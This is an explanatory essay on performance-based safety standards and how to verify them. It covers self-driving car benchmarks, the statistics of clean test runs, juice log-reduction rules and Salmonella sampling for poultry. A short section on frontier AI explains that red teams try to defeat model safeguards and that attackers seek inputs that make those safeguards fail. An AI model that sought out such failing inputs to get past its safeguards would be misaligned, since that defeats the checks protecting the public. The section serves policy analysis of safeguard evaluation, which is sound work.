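# Performance-based safety standards for AI and how to verify that they are met

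## What a performance-based standard is and why meeting it is hard to prove

A performance-based safety standard sets a result that a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder had to make the walls of a house solid, by whatever method he chose. Modern governments have written such standards for food, buildings, pipelines and car exhausts, and lawmakers now have to decide whether to write them for artificial intelligence. With any such standard, someone has to decide what result is good enough and find out whether the firm has achieved it.

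Hot bath water in a care home can badly scald a frail resident. A prescriptive rule to prevent this would require the owner to fit a mixing valve of a stated type to every bath. A performance-based standard would require that the water never come out hotter than, say, 43°C, and the owner could meet it with a valve, a cooler boiler or anything else that worked. A management-based rule would instead require the owner to work out how scalds could happen in that home, write a plan to prevent them, and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer named this kind of rule in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003).

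An inspector has to check each of these rules differently. She can see whether a valve is there. She can measure the water temperature, but a reading at noon on Tuesday does not show how hot the tap water was on Sunday night. To judge a plan, she has to know enough about plumbing and frail residents to tell whether the plan is good or only neatly written.

### Four kinds of rule and one confusing label

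The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) uses a grid to sort safety rules in two ways. The first is whether a rule requires an action (a means) or a result (an end). The second is whether it targets a single cause of harm ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

| | Means: the firm must do something | Ends: the firm must achieve something |
|---|---|---|
| **Single cause (micro)** | Build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. Common label: "prescriptive" | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. Common label: "performance-based" |
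| **Whole problem (macro)** | Set up and run a safety management programme. Common labels: "management-based", "safety case", and also "performance-based" | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. Common labels: "general duty", "liability" |

A macro-ends rule works through the threat of penalties or lawsuits after something goes wrong, and it specifies no precautions. Some rules combine means and ends, as when a regulator requires workers to wear protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end).

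"Performance-based" appears in two cells because people use it for two kinds of freedom. Under a micro-ends rule, the firm may choose any method that reaches the stated result. Under a macro-means rule, the firm may choose its own technology and routines, but it must carry out the required planning and need not reach any stated level of safety. The National Academies committee points out that macro-means rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they dictate how managers must manage. The US Office of Pipeline Safety nevertheless described its 2002 rule on pipeline integrity plans as written with a performance-based approach. The label is also attractive because "performance-based" has a good reputation among regulators, while "prescriptive" has a bad one. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, which gives the committee's early observations, calls the labelling "inconsistent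 and misleading" and adds that it hinders evaluation. For example, a study of firms that wrote good plans is weak evidence about firms that had to meet a numerical target.

Standards in the ends column vary greatly in how much freedom they leave. A duty to prevent injuries from plane crashes leaves almost every choice to the airline, while a duty to give aircraft enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly leaves it far fewer. A regulator can even specify a pump's performance so narrowly that only one design will meet the standard. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead therefore treat performance standards and design standards as the two extremes of a spectrum.

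### Ways to define "effective enough"

The simplest way to set the level is an absolute limit, such as 43°C for water at the tap or a maximum amount of sulphur dioxide from a chimney. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether it is met.

A standard can require a reduction factor, which is the ratio of the hazard before treatment to the hazard after it. A water filter, for example, might have to remove 99.9% of particles, a reduction factor of 1,000. Such a requirement suits a hazard whose starting level the firm does not control, but the amount left over still depends on the amount that came in. The same filter would leave a thousand particles out of a million, but a hundred thousand out of a hundred million.

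British safety law often requires firms to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed for the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The Court of Appeal set out that test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a fatal collapse in a coal mine. The test sets no numerical limit, so the required level of safety rises as precautions get cheaper or easier. Without a number, though, two honest engineers can disagree about whether a firm has met the standard.

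Finally, a regulator can require a new system to be at least as safe as a familiar benchmark, such as an existing machine or a human driver.

In all of these, a regulator can base the required level on the risk that people should have to bear or on what known technology can achieve. Starting from risk is more principled but much harder. It requires knowing how much harm a given exposure causes, which scientists often don't, and it may require an official to state openly how many deaths are acceptable. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites a survey of officials who help write American building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable putting a number on acceptable loss of life.

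Loose wording lets regulators avoid the discomfort of setting an exact limit. A railway rule can require that trackside plants not become "a fire hazard", or that they stay at least three feet from the rails. The loose version is closer to what the public cares about, but it leaves the inspector and the railway to argue over what it means. An inspector can enforce the tight version with a tape measure, but somebody first has to decide that three feet is enough.

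### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain has chosen a human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would have had without the vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase "careful and competent" already has a place in the law on human driving.

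This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law in Britain, had also put forward two other options: matching a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or being safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on which standard to use, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

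The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June 2026, sets out ten draft principles, none of which contains a number. Officials considered targets such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a level equal to the safest few per cent of drivers, but rejected both. Too few self-driving vehicles will be on British roads in the next few years to give statistically meaningful results. Collision records from some police forces have been unreliable. The transport secretary also has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before its collision figures are available.

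Assessors will therefore look at how the vehicle behaves: its control, its response to hazards, its compliance with traffic rules, its interactions with other road users and its adaptation to road conditions. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for these assessments. The government reasons that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is plausible, but the approach depends heavily on it. A driving examiner can infer a lot from forty minutes with a human learner because humans tend to fail in familiar ways, but the government accepts that self-driving vehicles differ from humans and may bring different risks.

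The consultation relies on American evidence that the benchmark can be met. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it is not convinced that such results will carry over to London's complex roads. One of the draft principles supports this caution by requiring comparisons with human drivers to come from comparable places and circumstances.

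As of December 2026 the benchmark is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027. The government plans the detailed regulations for the second half of that year, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but Popa (2026) found in September that no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage (*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The self-driving cars that Uber and Wayve put into service there that month each carry a licensed driver.

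### Validation, verification and proxy measures

Showing that a safeguard meets a standard requires both validation and verification. Validation means showing in advance that the safeguard can achieve the required result. Verification means checking that it does so in use. An engineer validates the bath's mixing valve on a bench by running water through it at every pressure and temperature the building might produce. The care home then verifies it with a thermometer every week.

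Neither job can replace the other. A valve that did well in a bench test can fail in the bathroom once limescale has built up, and a year of good thermometer readings does not show what the valve would do if the boiler overheated. The British scheme for self-driving vehicles includes both an authorisation test before a vehicle goes on the road and a mandatory annual report by the transport secretary on how the fleet has performed.

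Both jobs usually depend on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm. To enforce a rule meant to prevent scalds, for example, an inspector measures temperature instead of counting scalds. American nuclear regulators count unplanned reactor shutdowns. A shutdown is not dangerous in itself, but a plant that keeps shutting down probably has something wrong with it, and the regulator can step in before an accident. For this reason, participants in the workshop behind Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's article advised placing such indicators well below the ultimate objective, although this weakens their link to the harm. Collision statistics count the harm itself but arrive too late to prevent it.

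For some hazards there is nothing suitable to measure, so people have to rely on a model instead. A monitor can record what comes out of a smokestack, but nobody can record how a new building will perform in its first serious fire. Engineers simulate the fire, which means deciding which fires to consider and assuming how people will react to an alarm. The firm that wants approval often builds the model. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm chooses and interprets its data so that its own design looks safe, without lying.

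### What a run of clean tests proves

If an evaluator needs no model, can test the safeguard directly as often as she likes, and never sees it fail, how much has she learned?

Call the chance of failure in any one trial p, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single trial passes is 1 − p. The chance that n trials in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of p. To see which values it rules out, find the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

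(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Saying that the failure rate is below 3/n "with 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher, at least 95% of test runs of this length would have turned up a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this safeguard's failure rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator knew about the safeguard before testing it.

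With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. Whether that is low enough depends on how often people use the product. At a million uses a day, a safeguard with that failure rate would fail about a thousand times a day, yet it would have had a one in twenty chance of passing all 3,000 trials. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 4,700 trials in total, rather than 3,000, to establish a bound of one in a thousand.

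In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, a developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles without a death, or about 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car does no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

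All that driving would only show that the car was no worse than people are. RAND estimates that showing it is 20% safer would take far more, about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and a car that was 20% safer would have about 44. Chance alone typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just wide enough to be convincing. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, as well as models from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair for a fleet with two or three deaths, but the bell curve is a reasonable approximation when there are 44.

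More common harms are much easier to study. At average American rates, Waymo's 56.7 million miles would have produced about 0.6 deaths but more than 40 reported injuries, so those miles could support a claim about injuries but not much of a claim about deaths.

### Where the 3/n rule breaks down

The rule gives the best case, and real tests fall short of it in several ways.

A failure can be so rare that testing can't practically show whether the standard is met. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND paper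 mentions neither of its aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, which were nearly 25 years older.

Trials are rarely independent either. Three thousand laps of the same dry roundabout are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Conditions also change. Strictly speaking, the count of test miles restarts at zero when a car gets new software or moves to a new city. Another contributor to the same mailing list, writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the calculation assumes nothing changes but still finds it useful, because a safety claim that fails even under that generous assumption was far too optimistic. This engineer's own group asks how much test driving adds to the confidence that a developer already has from careful design. That is closer to how engineers reason, though it moves part of the burden of proof onto the earlier evidence.

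In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, describes several ways that comparisons can mislead. A developer may count only the crashes that were mostly its car's fault, or compare its record in easy driving conditions with an average that includes hard ones. A good overall rate can also hide a concentration of risk, for instance if self-driving cars kill fewer people in total but more pedestrians.

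Attackers are a bigger problem for the rule than any of this. The p in the formula is an average over the inputs the testers tried, but an attacker searches for an input that makes the safeguard fail. Once he finds one, he can reuse it and share it, so a failure rate of one in a thousand can become close to one in one. Similarly, a lock that three thousand random keys fail to open may still be easy for a locksmith. Against an attacker, it makes more sense to measure how much time, skill and money it takes to get through, although any such figure depends on who was trying.

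### When performance-based standards work

There is very little evidence on how well performance-based standards work compared with the alternatives. In their article on a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report finding no systematic studies that compared performance standards with other kinds of rules. They had asked the workshop participants and an international mailing list on regulation, and had searched the academic literature. Fourteen years after that article, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still judged the case for these standards to be largely theoretical.

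The workshop's findings are the considered opinions of experienced people. Many of them agreed that performance-based standards work well where a regulator can measure and verify the result, as with a continuous monitor in a smokestack. Firms can then look for the cheapest way to comply, and new technology does not make the rule obsolete. The standards are harder to apply to rare catastrophes, where someone has to predict the result. If the stakes are high and a known technology works well, requiring that technology may be better. Small firms often prefer this because finding their own solution costs money. One participant warned that a government that has to monitor every firm's results may end up "essentially running everything again".

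The participants also criticized prescriptive rules, which can be a "fig leaf" because nobody may know how much safety the required equipment provides. An owner who has fitted the approved valve has complied, regardless of the water temperature. A performance-based standard at least makes the regulator state the rule's purpose. Many regulators combine the two approaches, for example by prescribing a design but letting a firm opt out if it can show that its own method performs as well.

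Coglianese's later work is mostly about how performance standards fail. His essay in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes how American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not open the containers either, and some who did left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Early air bags passed a test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they endangered children and small adults. In both cases, firms met a standard that left out a safety risk. Firms can also cheat, as Volkswagen did on its diesel emissions tests. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese argues that the case for flexibility depends on the assumption that firms will achieve results close to those the rule requires. If they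 don't, they may save money by making the public less safe.

May looked at building rules in New Zealand and at food, fire and nuclear safety in the United States. He concluded from the wider literature that greater flexibility for firms and possible savings on compliance are fairly predictable effects of performance-based regulation. Most other effects depend on how the government designs and runs the system. His main concern is accountability. Prescriptive rules hold firms to account for whatever an inspector can easily see, which may be the wrong thing. Performance-based rules are supposed to hold firms to account for results, but observing or predicting the results can be expensive or impossible. May calls this the "Achilles' heel" of the approach, and New Zealand's leaky homes are his clearest example. The four cases show the problem in very different industries, but not how often it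 occurs.

The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018) concludes that the right kind of rule depends on the problem, the industry and the regulator's abilities. Engineers understand external corrosion of steel pipes well and have a standard remedy, a low-voltage current through the pipe, so US and Canadian regulators require it. Many combinations of steel, wall thickness and manufacturing method can keep a pipe from bursting, so the US regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the combination. For disasters that arise from many interacting causes, regulators have tended to fall back on management-based rules. Coglianese and Colton Crum have since argued for management-based rules for AI.

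### Frontier AI, safeguards and red teams

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One concern is that people will misuse them, for example to get help making a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban the accounts of people who misuse it. To find out how strong a safeguard is, they use a red team, a group of people who try to defeat it.

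In principle a regulator could set a level for these safeguards in any of the ways used elsewhere, such as limiting how often a red team gets through or comparing what a person can do with and without the model. Proving that a safeguard meets the level is harder than for a bath tap or a car. The worst harms are too rare for anyone to test a safeguard by waiting to count them. Developers also replace their models often, and each new model may respond differently to the same safeguard. And because the people the safeguard has to stop choose their own inputs, three thousand failed attempts by a red team are evidence only about that team, in the time it had, against that version of the model.

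## Fruit juice: a required reduction in bacteria

In 1996, unpasteurised apple juice from the company Odwalla carried *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of gut bacteria that can cause kidney failure. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) lists 56 reported illnesses in three states and one death. Food scientists had long relied on the acid in fruit juice to control such bacteria, but this strain can survive for weeks in refrigerated cider.

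The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a juice safety rule in 2001. Its central requirement, as currently worded in eCFR's *Process controls*, is that processors reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in their juice by at least "5 log", or 100,000-fold. The reduction must last for the juice's whole shelf life. Processors may use heat, ultraviolet light, high pressure or any other method they can show to work.

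The required reduction is part of a management-based rule, so each processor also needs a safety plan. Some commenters said FDA should require a plan or a reduction, but not both, and FDA kept both (FDA 2001). The required reduction sets how much treatment is enough, while the plan also has to cover hazards such as broken glass and mould toxins.

### Counting in logs

A log reduction is the base-10 logarithm of the count before treatment divided by the count after it:

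log reduction = log₁₀(bacteria before ÷ bacteria after)

Each log is a tenfold reduction in bacteria. A 1-log treatment kills 90% of the bacteria, a 2-log treatment kills 99%, and a 5-log treatment kills 99.999%. The logs of successive treatments add up, so a 2-log step followed by a 3-log step achieves a 5-log reduction, provided the second step kills bacteria that the first left alive.

If untreated juice contains 1,000 bacteria per litre, a 5-log treatment leaves 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 per litre, so about one litre in 100 contains a live bacterium. If the juice starts with a million per litre, the same treatment still meets the standard but leaves about ten in every litre.

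FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance, First Edition* (2004) puts the likely level in untreated juice at only 10 to 100 pathogens per gram, and calls the risk left after a 5-log treatment tolerable. At the top of that range, a thousandth of a bacterium per gram would survive on average, or about one per litre, since a litre of juice weighs about a kilogram. The actual risk is probably much lower, because a lot of juice contains no pathogens before treatment and pasteurisation usually kills far more than the rule requires.

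### Why five?

FDA took the 5-log figure from an advisory committee of food safety experts. The committee's working group estimated how much *E. coli* might typically occur in juice and added a customary 100-fold safety margin. It then considered a worst case, fruit smeared with cattle dung, and judged that 5 logs would cover that too. The figure also had precedents, since regulators already required 5 logs for eggs pasteurised in the shell and for fermented sausage.

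Some commenters wanted a 3-log reduction. They cited a survey of Maryland cider mills that found no *E. coli* on the apples, and argued that nobody knew the usual level of contamination well enough to set any number. FDA replied that 3 logs might be adequate in some circumstances but would not make juice safe in all of them. Another commenter wanted 7 logs, because *E. coli* had repeatedly turned out to be more resistant than expected. FDA answered that more resistant strains call for stronger treatment but not a different number. If bacteria become more resistant to heat, the old treatment no longer achieves a 5-log reduction, and the processor has to adjust it.

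One suggestion was to require only a 3-log reduction for apple juice, since that might be the most a processor could achieve without heat. FDA refused because it held that a standard must rest on safety, not on what certain technologies can do. Its reasoning still relies on expert judgement plus an added margin. When a commenter asked it to compare the protection from 5-, 6- and 7-log reductions, FDA replied without estimating the number of illnesses at each level.

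Others asked for zero *E. coli* O157:H7. FDA said that no one can show scientifically that a process reaches zero. The tests in several state surveys could not detect fewer than about one cell in 3.33 millilitres, so there could be almost 300 cells per litre despite a negative result.

### Proving that a treatment works

Testing the finished juice is therefore a poor way to prove compliance. By the 3/n rule, a laboratory would have to test 300 whole litres and find no bacteria to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one litre in 100 is contaminated. Processors instead prove that their treatment reduces bacteria by the required amount.

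Processors first choose the target microbe, which depends on both the juice and the treatment. *Salmonella* in orange juice has caused outbreaks. Apple juice has carried *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that appears to withstand heat better than the bacteria do. With ultraviolet light or chemicals, a different microbe may be the hardest to kill. FDA warned in 2001 that a new technology might kill the *E. coli* in apple juice and leave *Cryptosporidium* alive. Two years later, 144 people in Ohio caught *Cryptosporidium* from cider that a processor had treated with ozone.

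A challenge study then measures how many microbes the treatment kills. A laboratory adds a very large number of the target microbes to juice, treats it and counts the survivors. If it starts with 10 million per millilitre and finds no more than 100, the treatment has achieved a reduction of at least 5 logs. The starting number has to be high so that enough microbes survive to be counted. A firm that does not want pathogens in its factory can use a harmless substitute, called a surrogate, as long as it is at least as hard to kill.

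A study's result applies only to juice similar to the juice tested. In one study, the National Food Processors Association found that 3 seconds at 160°F (71°C) achieved a 5-log reduction in *E. coli* O157:H7, *Salmonella* and *Listeria* in apple, orange and white grape juice adjusted to a pH of 3.9. FDA accepts that treatment for juice of comparable acidity, but says that less acidic juice may need its own study.

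Heat at a constant temperature kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving bacteria each second. Microbiologists call the time needed to kill 90%, a 1-log reduction, the D-value, so treating juice for a time t gives a reduction of t/D logs. For apple juice, where *Cryptosporidium* is a concern, FDA recommends 6 seconds at 160°F, which would give 5 logs if D were 1.2 seconds. It also accepts 2.8 seconds at 165°F, 1.3 seconds at 170°F or 0.3 seconds at 180°F, so each extra 5°F cuts the time by about half.

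This regularity lets scientists calculate reductions too large to measure. The processors' association calculated that a typical process for shelf-stable juice achieves a 50,000-log reduction, which no experiment could confirm because the world does not contain nearly enough bacteria. FDA exempts shelf-stable juice from the 5-log requirement if the processor keeps a copy of the heating process with its hazard analysis.

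Once a study has established the time and temperature, these become the plan's "critical limits", which a factory worker can check without doing any microbiology. For the common continuous-flow pasteuriser, FDA recommends monitoring the temperature all the time. A pump and a holding tube of fixed size control how long the juice stays hot, and the firm should test the pump about twice a year. A trained person must revalidate the plan every year and after any change that could affect it. A pasteuriser's records cover every hour of production, unlike occasional readings at a bath tap, so an inspector can see from them if the temperature has been slowly falling for weeks.

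A processor without this proof violates the rule even if nobody has fallen ill. Flynn (2010) reports in *Juice Maker Must Reduce Microorganism Count* that FDA sent a warning letter to Juice Pac, a Kentucky company, over the 5-log requirement.

### The citrus exception

Citrus processors may count treatments to the outside of the fruit, such as washing and sanitising, towards the required reduction because sound peel should keep bacteria out. FDA's experiments showed that bacteria could enter oranges and survive, but its advisers judged this unlikely to pose a significant risk with intact fruit under current industry practice, and FDA kept the exception.

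It added a check on the finished juice, set out in eCFR's *Process verification for certain processors*. For every 1,000 gallons, the processor must test 20 millilitres for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. After one positive result, it must review its records. After two positives in seven tests, it must treat the extracted juice until it has fixed the problem.

FDA chose the threshold of two positives in seven tests to avoid false alarms. Properly treated juice would reach it by chance in only about one of every 1,000 series of seven. But if the treatment deteriorated until one sample in ten was positive, a given series of seven would still have an 85% chance of containing fewer than two positives, and so of missing the problem. FDA therefore suggests that firms also look for two positives in 17 tests, or three in 52, as an early warning.

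### Cooked meat and published proof

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which regulates meat and poultry, sets similar standards for cooking. The cooking guideline from FSIS (2021) gives these reductions:

| Product | Target | Log reduction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooked meat patties | *Salmonella* | 5 | 100,000 |
| Roast, corned and other cooked beef | *Salmonella* | 6.5 | about 3.2 million |
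| Cooked poultry | *Salmonella* | 7 | 10 million |

*Salmonella* serves as the proxy because heat that kills it will also kill most other pathogens in meat.

In the 1970s and 1980s the agency prescribed cooking times, temperatures and humidity for beef. It later replaced these rules with log-reduction targets and moved the old figures into a guidance document, Appendix A, as "safe harbors". A plant can follow the tables in Appendix A instead of producing its own scientific proof, but it must still show that its ovens reach the listed conditions. For example, beef that reaches 158°F throughout meets the target at once. A plant can instead use a challenge study, a validated computer model or published research.

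Many plants use the tables, so in practice they are back to following set times and temperatures under the performance-based standard. Few seem to want the extra freedom it allows. FSIS once published detailed advice for plants that wanted to justify a 5-log reduction by showing that their raw meat carried less *Salmonella* than usual, but it knew of no plant that had tried to do so.

Convenience also led plants to use the tables for food that nobody had tested. In a notice published with the guideline, FSIS (2021) explains that the original research covered only a few products. FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* warns that some plants were cooking poultry using the figures for beef and could be undercooking it. Dry ovens were another problem, because evaporation cools the surface of the meat and bacteria that dry out become harder to kill.

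After a *Listeria* outbreak in 2018, investigators found that a plant had cooked salt-cured, dried hams several times in sealed bags and cited Appendix A for each cooking. The tables did not cover meat that dry, and the *Listeria* may have survived. FSIS has since withdrawn the older versions and listed the products the tables do not cover. It still lets plants use the old figures for some common processes, including certain kinds of microwave cooking, until someone does the missing research.

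Even so, Food Safety Magazine reports that FSIS found *Salmonella* in only 0.05 to 0.06% of ready-to-eat samples, in data going back to 2009. Several outbreaks from such products seemed to come from poor hygiene or contamination after cooking rather than undercooking.

### Outbreaks before and after the juice rule

The juice rule took effect in stages between 2002 and 2004, with the smallest firms last. Vojdani and colleagues found 15 juice outbreaks in the seven years from 1995 to 2001, or 2.1 a year, and six in the four years from 2002 to 2005, or 1.5 a year. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because if nothing had changed, chance would still produce six or fewer outbreaks in four years about a quarter of the time. Reported illnesses rose from about 118 a year to 136, because the later outbreaks were larger.

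Better reporting may hide some of the improvement. From 1998, health authorities looked harder for food-borne outbreaks of every kind, and the number they recorded roughly doubled. But the rule was not the only change. Untreated juice began to carry warning labels in 1998. Odwalla had started pasteurising after its outbreak, and Flynn reports that the company pleaded guilty to 16 federal charges and agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine.

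The juice was unpasteurised in 12 of the 15 earlier outbreaks, and investigators did not know whether it was pasteurised in the other three. Of the six later outbreaks, one came from cider that campers had made for themselves, and another, with 213 illnesses, came from an orchard that was exempt because it sold only to consumers. Vojdani and colleagues write that only one of the six involved a processor covered by the rule, but their table marks four as covered. One of those four was the Ohio cider maker that used ozone. Another was an orange juice producer that was not following its validated plan, and 152 people fell ill. In the third case the juice was probably contaminated in a classroom, and the cause of the fourth remained unknown. The exempt orchard and the two non-compliant processors account for 94% of the illnesses. None of the six is a clear case of juice that received a true 5-log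 treatment and still made people ill.

In 2000, before the rule took effect, 88 people caught *Salmonella* in an outbreak linked to a plant that was following a validated 5-log plan. The plant treated the outside of its oranges, then shipped the juice elsewhere for bottling. The final rule requires processors to treat and package juice in the same facility.

The study ends in 2005, before a 2006 report of botulism from commercial carrot juice cited by UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's food and agriculture institute. Carrot juice has little acid, and the bacteria that cause botulism form spores that can survive ordinary pasteurisation. FDA's 2004 guidance had already warned about this hazard.

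### What makes the standard checkable

The hazard changes slowly, and nobody is trying to get the bacteria past the pasteuriser. Microbes can become more resistant, and fruit can become less acidic. Vojdani and colleagues reported in 2008 that late-season Valencia oranges had a pH as high as 4.4, when 10 to 15 years earlier it had rarely exceeded 4.0. A yearly review gives a processor a fair chance of catching changes at that pace.

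Scientists also know enough about how heat kills bacteria to apply laboratory results in a factory. A small cider mill can rely on someone else's challenge study if its juice is similar and it heats the juice for as long. Cheap instruments can record the dose, a temperature held for a time, for all the juice that passes through.

Measuring a treatment's dose is of little use unless studies have shown what that dose achieves. A cider maker can measure how much ozone it uses, but after the Ohio outbreak FDA concluded that no study had established which ozone treatment would achieve a 5-log reduction for any pathogen in apple juice.

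## Raw poultry: a limit on how often Salmonella is found

A juice maker can pasteurise its product, but a company that sells raw chicken cannot cook it, so some of its birds will carry live *Salmonella*. The US government accepts this, and since 1996 it has limited how often its inspectors may find the bacteria in a plant's products.

The limit was part of a reform of meat inspection that followed a 1993 outbreak of *E. coli* on the West Coast. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1996), required every meat and poultry plant to write sanitation procedures and a hazard control plan. Slaughter plants had to test for ordinary *E. coli*. Slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat also had to meet performance standards for *Salmonella*, and FSIS, the meat and poultry regulator, would do the *Salmonella* testing itself, according to its *Key Facts* (1996).

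The hazard control plan is called HACCP, for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant's staff list what could contaminate the meat at each step, choose the steps where they can prevent or reduce contamination, set a limit for each of those steps and record whether they keep to it. For example, a chicken plant might set a minimum concentration of disinfectant for the water in its chilling tank. Juice processors write the same kind of plan but must also prove that their treatment achieves a set log reduction. The 1996 reform did not require poultry plants to prove this. Because a plan that looked thorough could still do very little to reduce contamination, FSIS used the *Salmonella* tests to judge whether it worked.

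*Salmonella* was a sensible proxy. FSIS's *Issue Papers* (1997) explains that it was the most common bacterial cause of food-borne illness, and that it lives in the intestines of many mammals and birds and occurs often enough for inspectors to detect and monitor it. If FSIS had tested for a much rarer microbe, nearly every plant would have passed nearly every test, regardless of how good its plan was.

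### Twelve positives in 51 samples

FSIS based the limit for each product on its estimate of how common *Salmonella* was in that product nationally at the time, not on an estimate of how much *Salmonella* people can safely bring into their kitchens. For broilers, the young chickens sold as meat, the standard was 20%. In practice, a plant met the standard if no more than 12 of 51 samples were positive, according to the National Chicken Council's *Salmonella Pathogen Reduction Performance Standard* (2019).

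Twelve out of 51 is 23.5%, so the limit left some room for bad luck. To see how much, suppose that a share p of a plant's birds would test positive and that the samples are independent. The chance of getting exactly k positives is

C(51, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵¹⁻ᵏ

where C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 51 samples are the positive ones. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives the chance of passing. FSIS would withdraw its inspectors only after three failed sets in a row, so the table also gives the chance that a plant fails its first three sets, if nothing about the plant changes in the meantime.

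| True share of positive birds | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | about 1 in 500 million |
| 20% | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 19.8% | 52% |

A plant exactly at the 20% standard would fail about one set in five by chance (a false failure), and a plant at 30% would pass about one set in five (a false pass). Moving the limit makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely. If FSIS had allowed 10 positives instead of 12, the plant at 30% would pass only 7% of the time, but the plant at 20% would fail 44% of the time.

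The three-failure rule involves the same tradeoff. It almost eliminates the risk of closing a plant that meets the standard, but the plant at 30% has about a 50% chance of keeping its inspectors through its first three sets. Reducing both errors at once requires more samples. With 510 samples and a limit of 120 positives, the plant at 20% would pass about 98% of the time and the plant at 30% about 0.1% of the time. Results vary more in practice than in these calculations, because birds from the same flock tend to be contaminated together.

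### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef grinder, started its HACCP plan in June 1998. That November, FSIS began testing its finished product for Salmonella against the 7.5% limit for ground beef. The regulations, as the Fifth Circuit quotes them, treated a third consecutive failure as a "failure to maintain sanitary conditions" and a failure to maintain an adequate HACCP plan. FSIS would then suspend inspection, without which a plant cannot legally sell meat. Supreme failed the tests repeatedly and went to court.

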